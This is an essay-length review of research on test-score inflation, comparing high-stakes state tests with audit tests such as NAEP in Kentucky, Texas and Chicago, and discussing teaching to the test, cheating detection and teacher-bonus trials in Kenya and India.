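When the district switched tests, the median mathematics score dropped from 4.25 to 3.7. The published median had climbed back to 4.3 by 1990, but scores on Test C were about four months lower than in 1986. Under newer norms, the 1990 median on Test C was lower still, at 3.7.

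Third-graders in 1990 did about as well on the unfamiliar Test C as third-graders in 1987 had done on Test B, which was unfamiliar then. The two tests' scales are quite different, so the match may be partly luck, but much of the recovery in scores seems to have come from familiarity with Test B.

The gap varied a lot between schools. One school scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five scored higher on Test C, by about three months at most. Part of this spread comes from Test B's scale, which stretches out high scores.

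About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, a gap that can't be due to comparing different children.

To check motivation, the researchers gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same content and format, a few weeks after the official testing. If pupils weren't trying on the researchers' tests, or if teachers had taught the exact questions on the official one, scores should have dropped. They stayed within one month, or two percentile points, in every subject. The extra practice might have hidden a drop, since the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the other two, but the practice effect would have to be large to hide a drop of six months.

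Another sample of pupils took a test that the researchers had written to match Test B and the district's curriculum framework in content but not in format. Some questions were open-ended, and some multiple-choice questions had more than one right answer. Because such questions might be harder for anyone, the researchers first used pupils in two other districts to match scores on the new test to scores on Test B. After this adjustment, pupils still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points (seven months) in mathematics and 7 percentile points (three months) in reading.

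A changing intake doesn't explain the results either, because the average share of minority pupils hardly changed. Schools where that share grew did tend to fall further on Test C.

The reading results are harder to interpret. The median school's score fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and had recovered by only one month three years later. There was no gap between the tests in 1990, perhaps because scores on Test B had risen so little that there was hardly any gain to inflate. But the specially written test did show a gap in reading, and the average of the school medians showed a gap of about three months between Tests B and C.

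The four-month fall on Test C is also ambiguous, because in 1986 teachers were preparing pupils for that test. Pupils in 1990 may have known less mathematics, or they may have known just as much but lacked that preparation. The study gives good evidence that Test B overstated what pupils knew, but it can't establish whether the testing programme had made them better or worse at mathematics, because no audit test was given before the pressure began.

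### Kentucky and Texas: smaller gains on the national test

Researchers can't easily give a whole state an extra exam, so they usually compare gains on the state's own test with gains on NAEP. It helps that trained administrators, rather than the pupils' own teachers, give NAEP, and that each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more of the subject.

Scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose in every subject, most in reading and mathematics, according to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997). A panel that included Koretz had already told the legislature that the gains were exaggerated. The state's education commissioner took "strong exception" to this (Education Week, 1995). But in a survey of the state's teachers, reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and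 colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Barron (1998), examined how much of Kentucky's improvement was real. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob summarised the research as showing that Kentucky had gained substantially more on KIRIS, the state's own test, than on NAEP, a national one.

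Kentucky's fourth-graders averaged 211.6 in reading on NAEP in 1994 and 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points. But Lauress Wise pointed out in an analysis that the share of pupils left out of the results, because of disabilities or limited English, had grown from 3.9 percent to 8.9 percent. If the extra 5 percent had been included and had averaged 183, about 34 points below the pupils who took the test, the gain would have been only about 4 points and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The gain would have disappeared completely if they had averaged about 104, which seems very unlikely.

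Wise used results from KIRIS, which the state gave to all fourth-graders, to estimate the effect of the exclusions. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, a comparison of this kind showed that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported. NAEP was meant to check for inflation in KIRIS scores, but inflation from one year to the next matters less here because KIRIS was used only to compare the excluded pupils with others in the same year.

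Pupils in Texas had to pass a more famous test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared these gains with gains on NAEP. Since the two tests use different scales, they divided each gain by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A rise from 50 to 53 on a test with a standard deviation of 10 is a gain of 0.3 standard deviations.

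Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49, and 0.15 on NAEP. Pupils in the rest of the country were improving too. White pupils in Texas improved by 0.08 more than white pupils nationally, about a quarter of their TAAS gain, while Black and Hispanic pupils in Texas improved no more than Black and Hispanic pupils nationally. So part of each group's reading gain appeared on NAEP, but after subtracting the national improvement, only white pupils still had a gain.

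Texas did best on NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics, where different groups of pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend. The gains on TAAS were still much larger, although they covered slightly different years. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas did only slightly better than the country as a whole on NAEP, despite very large gains on TAAS.

The gap between black and white pupils in Texas also followed different trends on the two tests. It was large and widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because pupils who already get nearly everything right on a test have little room to improve. But a ceiling would also have held down the average gain on TAAS, so it can't explain why gains were larger there than on NAEP.

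Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests, one in mathematics and two in science. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated. Individual pupils' TAAS scores correlated moderately with their scores on the other tests, at 0.42 to 0.53, which is a little lower than usual. But schools' average TAAS scores were almost unrelated to their averages on the other tests, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.21, even though school averages on those three tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88.

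One explanation is that pupils in the same school get the same preparation, so their ranking doesn't change much, while schools differ in how much they drill. If so, teaching to the test preserves rankings only when everyone prepares to a similar degree. Klein and colleagues were rightly reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools in one part of the state. They considered narrow preparation for TAAS a plausible explanation for their main result, the difference from NAEP, but said they didn't know the cause.

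No Child Left Behind required states to consider their NAEP results alongside their own, so such comparisons became routine. They often use the percentage of pupils who reach a "proficient" level, which makes them harder to interpret, because the same improvement moves more pupils over the line if many of them are close to it. On a later Kentucky state test, the share of fourth-graders rated proficient in reading rose from 48.8 to 53.0 percent in the years up to 2019. *New NAEP results for Kentucky also disappoint*, a post by the Bluegrass Institute, an advocacy group, reports that the NAEP figure for 2019 was 35 percent, no better than in 2013. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain on the state test was about a tenth of a standard deviation. An equal gain on NAEP would have added about 4 percentage points, and a sample survey could miss a change that small.

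The group had earlier compared the state test with a commercial one called EXPLORE, which doesn't have NAEP's sampling error. The gap between the two tests grew from 5 points to 14 in three years in eighth-grade reading, but only from 11 to 12 in mathematics. Even the Bluegrass Institute thought this was much milder than what had happened with KIRIS.

### Chicago: no extra gain on the state test

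Chicago gives a better idea of what happens when a school system raises the stakes, because there are data from before and after. From the 1996–97 school year, pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or attend summer school. Most who failed again had to repeat the year. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' records to predict what scores would have been if earlier trends had continued. By 2000, scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. Scores stayed roughly flat in other large midwestern cities without such a policy.

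Pupils in Chicago also took a state test, IGAP, which did not affect promotion or probation. Chicago had been catching up with other poor districts in Illinois on this test since 1993. In grades 3 and 6 it kept catching up at about the same pace, with no jump in 1997, though there was some sign of a jump in grade 8. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends, the policy seemed to have had a slightly negative effect on IGAP scores.

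The part of the gain that was due to the policy appears on the Iowa test but, it seems, not on IGAP. Comparing only the beginning and end of the decade would miss this difference and suggest that the gains carried over in full, because Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on both tests. IGAP scores were already rising before the new policy, however, so their improvement is weak evidence that the policy worked.

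Jacob thought the data didn't settle the matter. The Iowa test had more plain computation, while IGAP put more weight on problem-solving and sometimes allowed several right answers. Pupils surely tried harder on the Iowa test after 1996, and they may have tried less hard on IGAP, which had arguably been the more important test before then because newspapers published its results every year. The IGAP comparison also stops in 1998, two years into the policy, when the effect on the Iowa test was still growing, so any slower improvement in general skills would have come too late to show up.

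He also objected to treating gains as worthless just because they don't appear on another exam. A child who gets better at adding fractions has learned something useful, whether or not IGAP tests it. That is a fair defence of the teaching, but it doesn't make the Iowa score a better measure of how well pupils know the rest of mathematics.

Chicago's schools also changed who took the test. Low-scoring pupils in special education often didn't count towards a school's results, and by 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points. The increase was mostly in the lowest-achieving schools, where placements rose by about half among sixth-graders with weak earlier scores. Teachers also held back more pupils in the grades before those where the test decided promotion. The share of second-graders repeating the year doubled in 1997.

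Removing low-scoring pupils can't account for much of the gain. If a school removes 3 percent of its pupils and they would have scored 1.5 standard deviations below average, the average for the rest rises by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated gains were 0.2 to 0.3. They hardly changed when Jacob included pupils whose scores the district had left out of its official results.

Gains in mathematics and reading, which counted, were roughly two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, which didn't. Science and social studies scores still rose, so schools don't seem to have abandoned those subjects. But weaker pupils gained less in them than their classmates did, which suggests that schools cut time on these subjects mainly for the pupils most at risk of failing.

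### Is lax security the real cause?

Phelps thinks researchers have misread all this evidence. In his view, lax security causes score inflation, and high stakes do not. When schools buy a test off the shelf, keep it in a cupboard and use the same questions every year, some teachers will cheat and others will learn the questions unintentionally. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), Phelps points out that all but one of the tests behind Cannell's finding had no formal consequences for anyone. Shepard and others called them high-stakes because newspapers reported the results, but Phelps says that definition covers nearly every large test and makes the term useless.

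He has a point about the word, and saying that *pressure* causes inflation would be clearer. But we can't tell from this whether the pressure works through cheating or through teaching.

Phelps tried to test his explanation with Cannell's data. For each state, he took its lead over the national average on its commercial test and subtracted its lead on NAEP. Wisconsin was 20.3 points above average on its commercial test and 14 on NAEP, so he put its inflation at 6.3 points. He then ran a regression on 20 states to see which factors went with more inflation. States with a high-stakes test had about 6.5 points less inflation, although this was only marginally significant. Tight security and changing the questions made no detectable difference, though they should matter most if he is right.

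He accepts that the regression is crude, and that some states may have described the security of a different test from the one in his data. Another problem is that the strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, but he had measured inflation by subtracting NAEP scores, so a state that did badly on NAEP by chance would automatically seem to have more inflation. The high stakes in the regression also belonged to *other* tests in the same states, so the result can't settle whether stakes inflate scores on the test that carries them.

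His criticisms of the 1991 district study are more serious. It was a conference paper with preliminary results from one site, and nobody can replicate it because the district and the tests are still secret. He also questions the expectation that two tests from different publishers will agree. Of the four states whose primary-school mathematics standards he compared, only Arizona expected third-graders to answer questions about a circle graph, and only North Carolina expected them to work out permutations. If a curriculum changes over four years, pupils will naturally do worse on the old test.

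This is a good objection to the comparison between Tests B and C, but it doesn't explain why pupils also did worse on the test the researchers wrote to match Test B's content. Differences in norms don't explain the mathematics gap either, because adjusting for them made it bigger. TAAS was a Texas test with no national norms.

The parallel form is the best evidence on whether teachers cheated. If they had leaked the questions on Test B or corrected the answer sheets afterwards, pupils should have done worse on a fresh version that the researchers gave them, but they did about equally well. The sample was small, about 135 pupils, and happened to score higher than the district as a whole, so cheating in weaker schools might have gone undetected. Phelps argues instead that if pupils tried just as hard on a test that didn't count, the official test can't have had real stakes. But the pressure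 in this district was on the teachers, and eight-year-olds may well try equally hard on any test their teacher hands out.

Cheating is harder to rule out in Texas, because teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, whereas outsiders ran NAEP. The state published the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next, so memorising old questions wouldn't have been enough, but the new questions looked much like the old ones. In Chicago, Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating increased after the policy began, but estimated that it could explain only an extremely small part of the gains.

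Phelps also argues that audits are unreliable because pupils don't take low-stakes tests seriously. Low effort matters less when researchers compare trends, for the reason given earlier, but it remains a problem in Chicago, where effort probably changed on at least one of the tests. The Nonpartisan Education Review, which publishes some of his work, criticizes later studies of several tests for not controlling for how schools administered them or what they covered. Most comparisons with NAEP do have this flaw, which makes the matched test and the parallel form especially valuable.

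Finally, he argues that university entrance exams and professional licensing exams show no inflation, despite very high stakes, because their security is tight. Neal's figures for the American accountants' exam suggest otherwise. The pass rate on its regulation section dropped when the format changed but the content hardly did, so coaching seems a likelier cause of the earlier, higher scores than leaked questions.

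Phelps maintains that coaching barely works. He cites a review of courses for the SAT, an entrance exam, which estimated the gain at 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on the mathematics section. The fall from the 67th percentile to the 51st in the 1991 study is larger, at about 0.4 standard deviations. But a school can do far more than a short commercial course, because it teaches pupils all year and can drop material the test leaves out.

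## Inside the test: which questions improve?

A school that drops untested topics and a school that teaches well can report the same rise in scores, but the difference should show up in the individual questions. Suppose a test has 20 questions on topics that come up every year and 20 on topics that appear only occasionally. At the first school, the share of right answers rises from 60 to 80 percent on the yearly topics and stays at 60 percent on the others. At the second, it rises from 60 to 70 percent on both. Each school gains 10 percentage points overall. A teacher at a third school could add the same 10 points by filling in blank answers after the pupils have gone home, but that gain would appear on whichever questions the teacher filled in.

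If teachers prepare pupils for the predictable parts of a test, scores on those parts should rise fastest. Koretz led a five-year project based on this idea. The Institute of Education Sciences describes the project in *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011). His team obtained results for individual questions from New York, Texas and Massachusetts.

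### Topics that come up every year

Each question on a state test belongs to a standard, which is one entry on the state's official list of what pupils should learn. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) worked out how many points came from each standard on tests from these three states. Half of a test's points often came from a small number of standards, which stayed much the same from year to year, while other standards never appeared. In Texas mathematics, though, the test makers spread the points fairly evenly.

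They then ran a regression to see whether pupils did better on standards that had carried a lot of weight the year before, since teachers can look at last year's test but not at this year's. Pupils tended to do better on those standards. Where a test spreads its points evenly across standards, as in Texas mathematics, teachers have little reason to favour one, but researchers also have little variation to study and could easily miss a real effect.

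Students may do better on the heavily tested standards because those standards are easier, or so central to mathematics that every teacher would spend weeks on them anyway. A researcher can check for this with a falsification test, which looks for an effect that should be absent if teaching to the test is the right explanation. Teachers haven't seen next year's test, so its weights shouldn't predict this year's scores once the regression controls for last year's weights.

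Jennings and Bearak had no classroom data, so their study can't distinguish reallocation, such as spending three extra weeks on fractions, from coaching pupils in the way fractions usually appear on the test. The regression also compares questions with one another, so the coefficient could be the same whether pupils improved on every standard, but most on the frequently tested ones, or got worse on the rarely tested ones.

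Counting standards probably also understates how predictable a test is. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, give the example of a standard that includes rotating, transforming and enlarging shapes on a grid. The test counts as covering that standard even though its questions only involve rotations. New York had also written some of its standards so narrowly that they nearly determined the question.

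They also cite two earlier studies of who gains from predictable questions. In one, schools improved more on "teachable" questions than on others, especially schools with disadvantaged pupils. In the other, black and Hispanic pupils narrowed the gap with white pupils on New York's state mathematics tests, mainly on the standards that predictably appeared. This may help explain why the gap between black and white pupils in Texas shrank on the state's test but not on NAEP.

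### The same sum in a different layout

The format of a question can matter as much as its topic. In an example that Shepard gave in 1988, 86 percent of pupils got decimal problems right when the numbers were set out vertically, but only 46 percent did when they were set out horizontally. If every question on the test had used the vertical layout, the total score would not have shown this gap.

The horizontal version is harder for anybody, so coaching doesn't explain the whole 40-point gap. In 12.07 + 3.4, for example, the vertical layout already lines up the decimal points. In the horizontal layout the pupil has to do it, and one who lines up the last digits instead will get 12.41 rather than 15.47. To find out how much of the gap came from practice with one layout, a researcher would need to test pupils without that practice. If they scored, say, 60 percent on the vertical problems and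 46 percent on the horizontal ones, 14 points of the gap would be due to difficulty and the other 26 to practice.

Still, the vertical score was misleading whatever the cause, because anyone who read it as "86 percent of these pupils can handle decimals" would have expected those pupils to know where the decimal point goes.

Adults are sensitive to the look of a question as well. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a study of mathematics questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Test-takers found a question easier if it shared both its mathematics and its style with another question than if it shared only the mathematics. Questions with the familiar style and *different* mathematics were generally the hardest of all. Koretz and Béguin suggest that a focus on style might distract people from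 the content, though they don't claim to know. (Researchers who reword benchmark questions to check AI models are relying on the same comparison.)

People disagree about whether a format effect counts against a test. After No Child Left Behind became law, the board that oversees NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP as a check on state tests. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, and that a discrepancy should cause concern only if differences between the tests, such as format and difficulty, couldn't explain it. Koretz and Béguin object that this confuses the test with what it is supposed to measure. If pupils can do the mathematics only in the state's format, a discrepancy caused by format is itself a reason for concern. They are right about format in most cases. Difficulty is a better excuse for a discrepancy, because a test that is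 far too hard or too easy for most pupils will miss real improvement.

### Audit questions inside the live test

A separate audit test has the problems of effort, timing and missing pupils described in the previous section. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, high-stakes tests with some audit questions mixed in. The same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day, and they have no reason to try less hard on either if they can't tell which is which.

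Some audit questions cover parts of the subject that the test normally leaves out. Others cover the usual material in an unusual style. If the regular questions on Pythagoras's theorem always use triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 or their multiples, an audit question could use shorter sides of 4 and 6 and allow a calculator. Pupils couldn't get the answer, about 7.2, from memorised triples.

It is hard to know how difficult an audit question would have been without coaching. As Neal explained, test makers repeat some questions from year to year to compare scores. They assume that a repeated question stays equally difficult, so if more pupils get it right, the pupils must have improved. Coaching breaks that assumption. If the share of right answers on the repeated questions rises from 60 to 75 percent over two years, but only 5 of those 15 points come from learning, the test makers will still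 count all 15 as learning. If they then add an audit question and 55 percent of pupils get it right, nobody can tell whether pupils have been coached on the other questions or the new one is harder.

Including the audit question from the first year solves this. If the share of correct answers rose from 50 to 55 percent on the audit question and from 60 to 75 percent on the repeated questions, the extra 10 points on the repeated questions would be a sign of inflation. But in the first year nobody knows which patterns will recur or which of them teachers will exploit, and teachers then see the audit questions along with the rest. Koretz and Béguin consider compromises, such as preparing several sets of audit questions at the start and rotating them.

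Another option is to give both kinds of question to pupils in a different state, where nobody has prepared for either. That requires schools to spend time on someone else's test, and the two states may teach different things. Pupils may also give up on the harder-looking questions when nothing depends on the result. In one high-school trial that Koretz and Béguin knew of, most students didn't answer the difficult open-ended questions.

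Koretz and colleagues tried the method in New York, where eighth-grade scores on the state mathematics test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores had over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents both said publicly that the results were misleading. Because the inflation was already well known, the researchers were testing whether audit questions could detect it, not measuring its size.

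The researchers ran three trials with mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. In the first, they put six audit questions into each version of a test that the state used to try out new material, but the samples were small and pupils may not have tried hard. In the second, they put audit questions into the real test, but could use no more than four per version. The third became possible by chance, because the state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before. The researchers used these questions as the audit.

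The audit questions were introduced too late to measure their difficulty before any coaching, so the researchers compared which pupils had the biggest gap in performance between regular and audit questions. They focused on "bubble" pupils, who had scored no more than three points below the "proficient" mark the year before. A school that wants a higher proficiency rate has the most to gain from drilling these pupils.

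In fourth grade, bubble pupils had a larger gap than other pupils in all seven versions of the test with usable data, and every difference was statistically significant. Poverty had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the third trial, which had the most data, its effect was about a third as strong as that of being a bubble pupil.

The audit worked less well in the other grades. In most of the seventh-grade versions, the audit questions were barely harder than the regular ones, so they probably weren't unfamiliar enough to work as an audit. The researchers had kept many of the changes small so that only predictability would differ. In one grade of the third trial, the state seemed to have made its regular questions less predictable too, which may have left little for the audit to detect. A school system that finds no gap therefore can't be sure whether its scores are sound or its audit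 questions are too much like the regular ones.

There is a statistical problem too, because a difference between two scores is much noisier than either score. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between pupils and not luck. If two scores are equally spread out, have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, and correlate at $c$, the reliability of the difference between them is

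$$\frac{\tfrac12(r_1 + r_2) - c}{1 - c}$$

A long regular section might have a reliability of 0.9 and a handful of audit questions 0.4. If scores on the two correlate at 0.55, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.22. Koretz and colleagues had to accept gaps with reliabilities as low as 0.05. A gap that unreliable is almost useless for judging an individual pupil, though its average over thousands of pupils can still be informative. Noise like this also makes real effects harder to find, so the consistent fourth-grade result is more impressive than it looks.

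But the result depends on the assumption that bubble pupils would have had the same gap as everyone else if nobody had drilled them. Koretz and colleagues think this is reasonable, since many audit questions differed from regular ones only in incidental ways. I'm less sure that it holds for bubble pupils.

The audit questions were harder overall in fourth grade. The strongest pupils may get both kinds of question right and the weakest get both wrong, so the gap between scores on the two kinds would be largest for pupils in the middle, with or without drilling.

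### Cheating leaves different traces

Reallocation and coaching change what pupils can do on a test, while cheating by teachers changes the answers directly. In a 2003 study, Jacob and Levitt developed a way to detect this cheating in Chicago's test records by looking for two signs in each classroom.

One sign was a large jump in scores that vanished the next year. Pupils usually keep at least part of what they learn, but they learn nothing when a teacher corrects their answer sheets. The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as a run of identical answers from many pupils in the same class, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. Two pupils guessing on six questions with four options each will give the same six answers about once in 4,096 tries, so guessing is not a plausible explanation when half a class gives the same answers.

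Either sign can appear without cheating. An excellent teacher may produce a big jump in scores, and a class that has just studied percentages may get the same run of percentage questions right. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classrooms with both signs, and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Chicago's school authorities later let them retest some classes under tighter control. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns largely kept their gains.

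The estimate is a minimum because the method catches clumsy cheating best. A teacher who changes different answers for each pupil, or who teaches the real questions the week before the test, leaves much less of a pattern. The method also can't detect coaching, since pupils who have learned a trick for one type of question produce natural-looking answer sheets.

A more direct approach is to ask the same pupils the same questions again. The later version of *Myths of official measurement*, a study of schools in India, did this with official and independent tests and found that reported achievement was twice as high in the official data. Reallocation and coaching can't easily explain the gap, because the questions were the same. The gap was smaller in grades where pupils got several different test booklets and outsiders graded them, which suggests manipulation, although pupils may also have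 tried less hard on the independent test.

The earlier version of *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020) concludes that ordinary school tests may be compromised even without strong incentives. This is better evidence than the regression in *Source of Lake Wobegon* for that article's argument that poor security can inflate scores whatever the stakes. It doesn't support the further claim that poor security is the *only* cause.

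Sometimes the overall distribution of scores is enough to reveal manipulation. New York's high-school students take the Regents Examinations, which teachers at their own schools used to grade. If graders are impartial, the number of students should change smoothly from one mark to the next. For example, the smooth curve might predict 1,000 students at each of the three marks just below the pass mark. If only 600 are at each, and there are 1,200 more students than expected just above the pass mark, the obvious explanation is that graders gave extra points to 1,200 students who had narrowly failed.

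*Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that graders raised about 40 percent of the scores that had fallen just short of the cutoff. The original analysis led to a Wall Street Journal report and then to major reforms by the state. The manipulation stopped after the reforms, which is strong evidence that grading, rather than some quirk in the exams, had caused the pile-up of scores at the cutoff.

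This method gives a good estimate of how many scores graders changed, but it can't identify which students just above the line really passed. It also misses inflation spread evenly over the range of marks, which includes most of what coaching would produce. The problem looks larger in the pass rate than in the average score. If 10 percent of students fall just short and graders give 40 percent of them an average of 3 extra points, the pass rate rises by 4 percentage points, while the average score rises by only 0.12 points.

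*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) used the reforms to estimate that lifting a student's score just over a cutoff raised the chance of graduating from high school by 27 percent. Among students near the cutoff, graders were more likely to help those with stronger records, but weaker students benefited more in total because more of them scored near it. The paper also estimates that the gap in graduation rates between black and white students would have been about 5 percent larger without the manipulation. These students did not learn more by being given the points, so a higher graduation rate alone is not evidence that a school's test scores reflect learning.

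## Trials and later lives: when pressure produces real learning

Chicago and Texas raised the stakes for all their schools at once, so researchers could only estimate what scores would have been otherwise. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which schools can earn a reward for higher scores. The two groups differ only by chance at first, so if scores rise faster in the schools with the reward, the reward is the likely cause. Trials in Kenya and India both found higher scores on the rewarded test, but their results conflicted on whether pupils had learned anything more general.

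### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that had below-average results. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. Teachers won prizes if their school had one of the highest or most improved average scores in the district exams for grades 4 to 8. Those at the top schools each got a suit worth about 51 dollars, and lower prizes included tea sets and bed linen. All the prizes were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical month's salary.

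The charity worried that teachers would raise the average by encouraging weak pupils to drop out, so its formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam got 15 marks out of 100, less than the 25 that guessing would probably earn, and a pupil who missed the English essay got zero.

This rule affected the results more than anything that happened in lessons. By the second year, the schools with prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula, and about two-thirds of that lead came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38 marks, while an absent pupil counted for about 13, so each extra test-taker added about 25 marks to the school's total. Participation was 7 percentage points higher, which raised a school's average by about 1.8 marks, or 0.14 standard deviations. Better performance by the pupils who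 sat the exams added only about 0.08. The extra test-takers were already enrolled, and the dropout rate didn't change.

Among pupils who sat the district exams, second-year scores were 0.14 standard deviations higher in the schools with prizes, but the difference was only marginally significant. The charity also gave pupils a free exam that did not affect the prizes. On this audit test, the two groups of schools did about equally well.

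The exam format may explain why the gain didn't carry over. The district exams were almost entirely multiple-choice, but in the second year the charity's exam mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. In the first year, when both were multiple-choice, the estimated gains were about 0.05 on each, too small to distinguish from zero. The charity's second English exam included four fairly hard multiple-choice questions alongside 70 fill-in questions. The prizes raised the share of right answers by 3.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points on the others. Kenyan teachers tell pupils in preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which would produce this pattern, though four questions are weak evidence.

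Head teachers reported more of these preparation sessions in the schools with prizes. Teachers were absent about 20 percent of the time, and the prizes didn't change that. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere.

A test given a year later can show whether pupils crammed the material and then forgot it, which an immediate second test can't. After the prizes ended, the lead on the district exams shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This drop doesn't establish that the learning faded, because many pupils had left the sample by then, and Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that the rest had kept the whole gain, or none of it. The result on the charity's exam is also imprecise. It is compatible with a real gain of up to about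 0.11 standard deviations, and the difference between the two exams was not statistically significant.

### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers could earn a bonus based on the whole school's improvement. In another 100, the bonus depended on the improvement of each teacher's own pupils, and a further 100 schools had no bonus. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In the first year, the first 5 points earned nothing, to allow for what pupils forget over the summer. A first-year gain of 15 points would therefore have paid 5,000 rupees, when a typical monthly salary was around 8,000.

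After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu.

To find out whether this was more than drill, the researchers asked a testing company to write two kinds of question. About 70 percent resembled the textbook exercises, and the rest tested the same skills in an unfamiliar way. If the textbook always asks for 34 + 27, for example, an unfamiliar version might ask what to add to 34 to make 61. Pupils in the schools with bonuses did better on both kinds, with no significant difference between the two gains. They also improved about as much on new questions (3.9 percentage points in the second year) as on questions from earlier tests (4.3 points). Question format made a clear difference only in second-year Telugu, where pupils gained 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the rest.

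The unfamiliar questions counted towards the bonus, so they weren't a true audit test, although it is hard to coach pupils for a question whose form you can't predict. Teachers earned nothing for results in science and social studies, but pupils in the bonus schools did better on those tests too, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. A second mathematics test would have missed any harm from taking time away from other subjects.

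The improvement in mathematics and Telugu statistically accounted for nearly all of the improvement in science and social studies. Telugu accounted for more of it than mathematics did, perhaps because a child who reads better also understands more of a science question. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that pupils may instead have picked up test-taking skills that helped them in every subject. The gains on open questions in mathematics and Telugu make this less likely but don't rule it out for science and social studies.

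### Why the trials came out differently

Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a version of the multitask model to explain why a bonus might work well in India. A bonus can shift a teacher's effort from ordinary teaching to drill, but it can also increase total effort. Suppose an hour of drill teaches a quarter as much as an hour of ordinary teaching. A hardworking teacher responds to a bonus by cutting ordinary teaching from 20 hours a week to 14 and adding 8 hours of drill. Her pupils now learn as much as they would from 16 hours of ordinary teaching, which is less than before. Another teacher, who used to do only 5 hours of ordinary teaching, cuts it to 4 and also adds 8 hours of drill. His pupils now learn as much as they would from 6 hours of ordinary teaching, which is more than before.

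Indian teachers were absent about a quarter of the time, so they had plenty of room to increase their effort. But Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often, and neither trial improved attendance. Low effort may help to explain why the bonus worked in India, but not why the results in Kenya were different.

A better explanation is that the Kenyan scheme offered easier ways to win. Persuading one absent pupil to sit the exams raised a school's total as much as the average score gain did across 15 pupils. In India, outside teams gave the tests at each school, and about the same share of pupils missed them with and without bonuses. No Indian test was more than 43 percent multiple-choice, and teachers couldn't predict the form of the unfamiliar questions. Multiple-choice tricks therefore helped less than in Kenya.

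In interviews, 64 percent of Indian teachers in the schools with bonuses said they had done some special preparation for the tests, compared with 32 percent in the other schools. They were also more likely to mention practice tests and extra classes after hours. The Kenyan homework survey is a reason to be careful with such answers, but the pupils of Indian teachers who reported these activities generally improved more. If both schemes mainly produced test preparation, the Indian version may have taught more because the test was harder to game.

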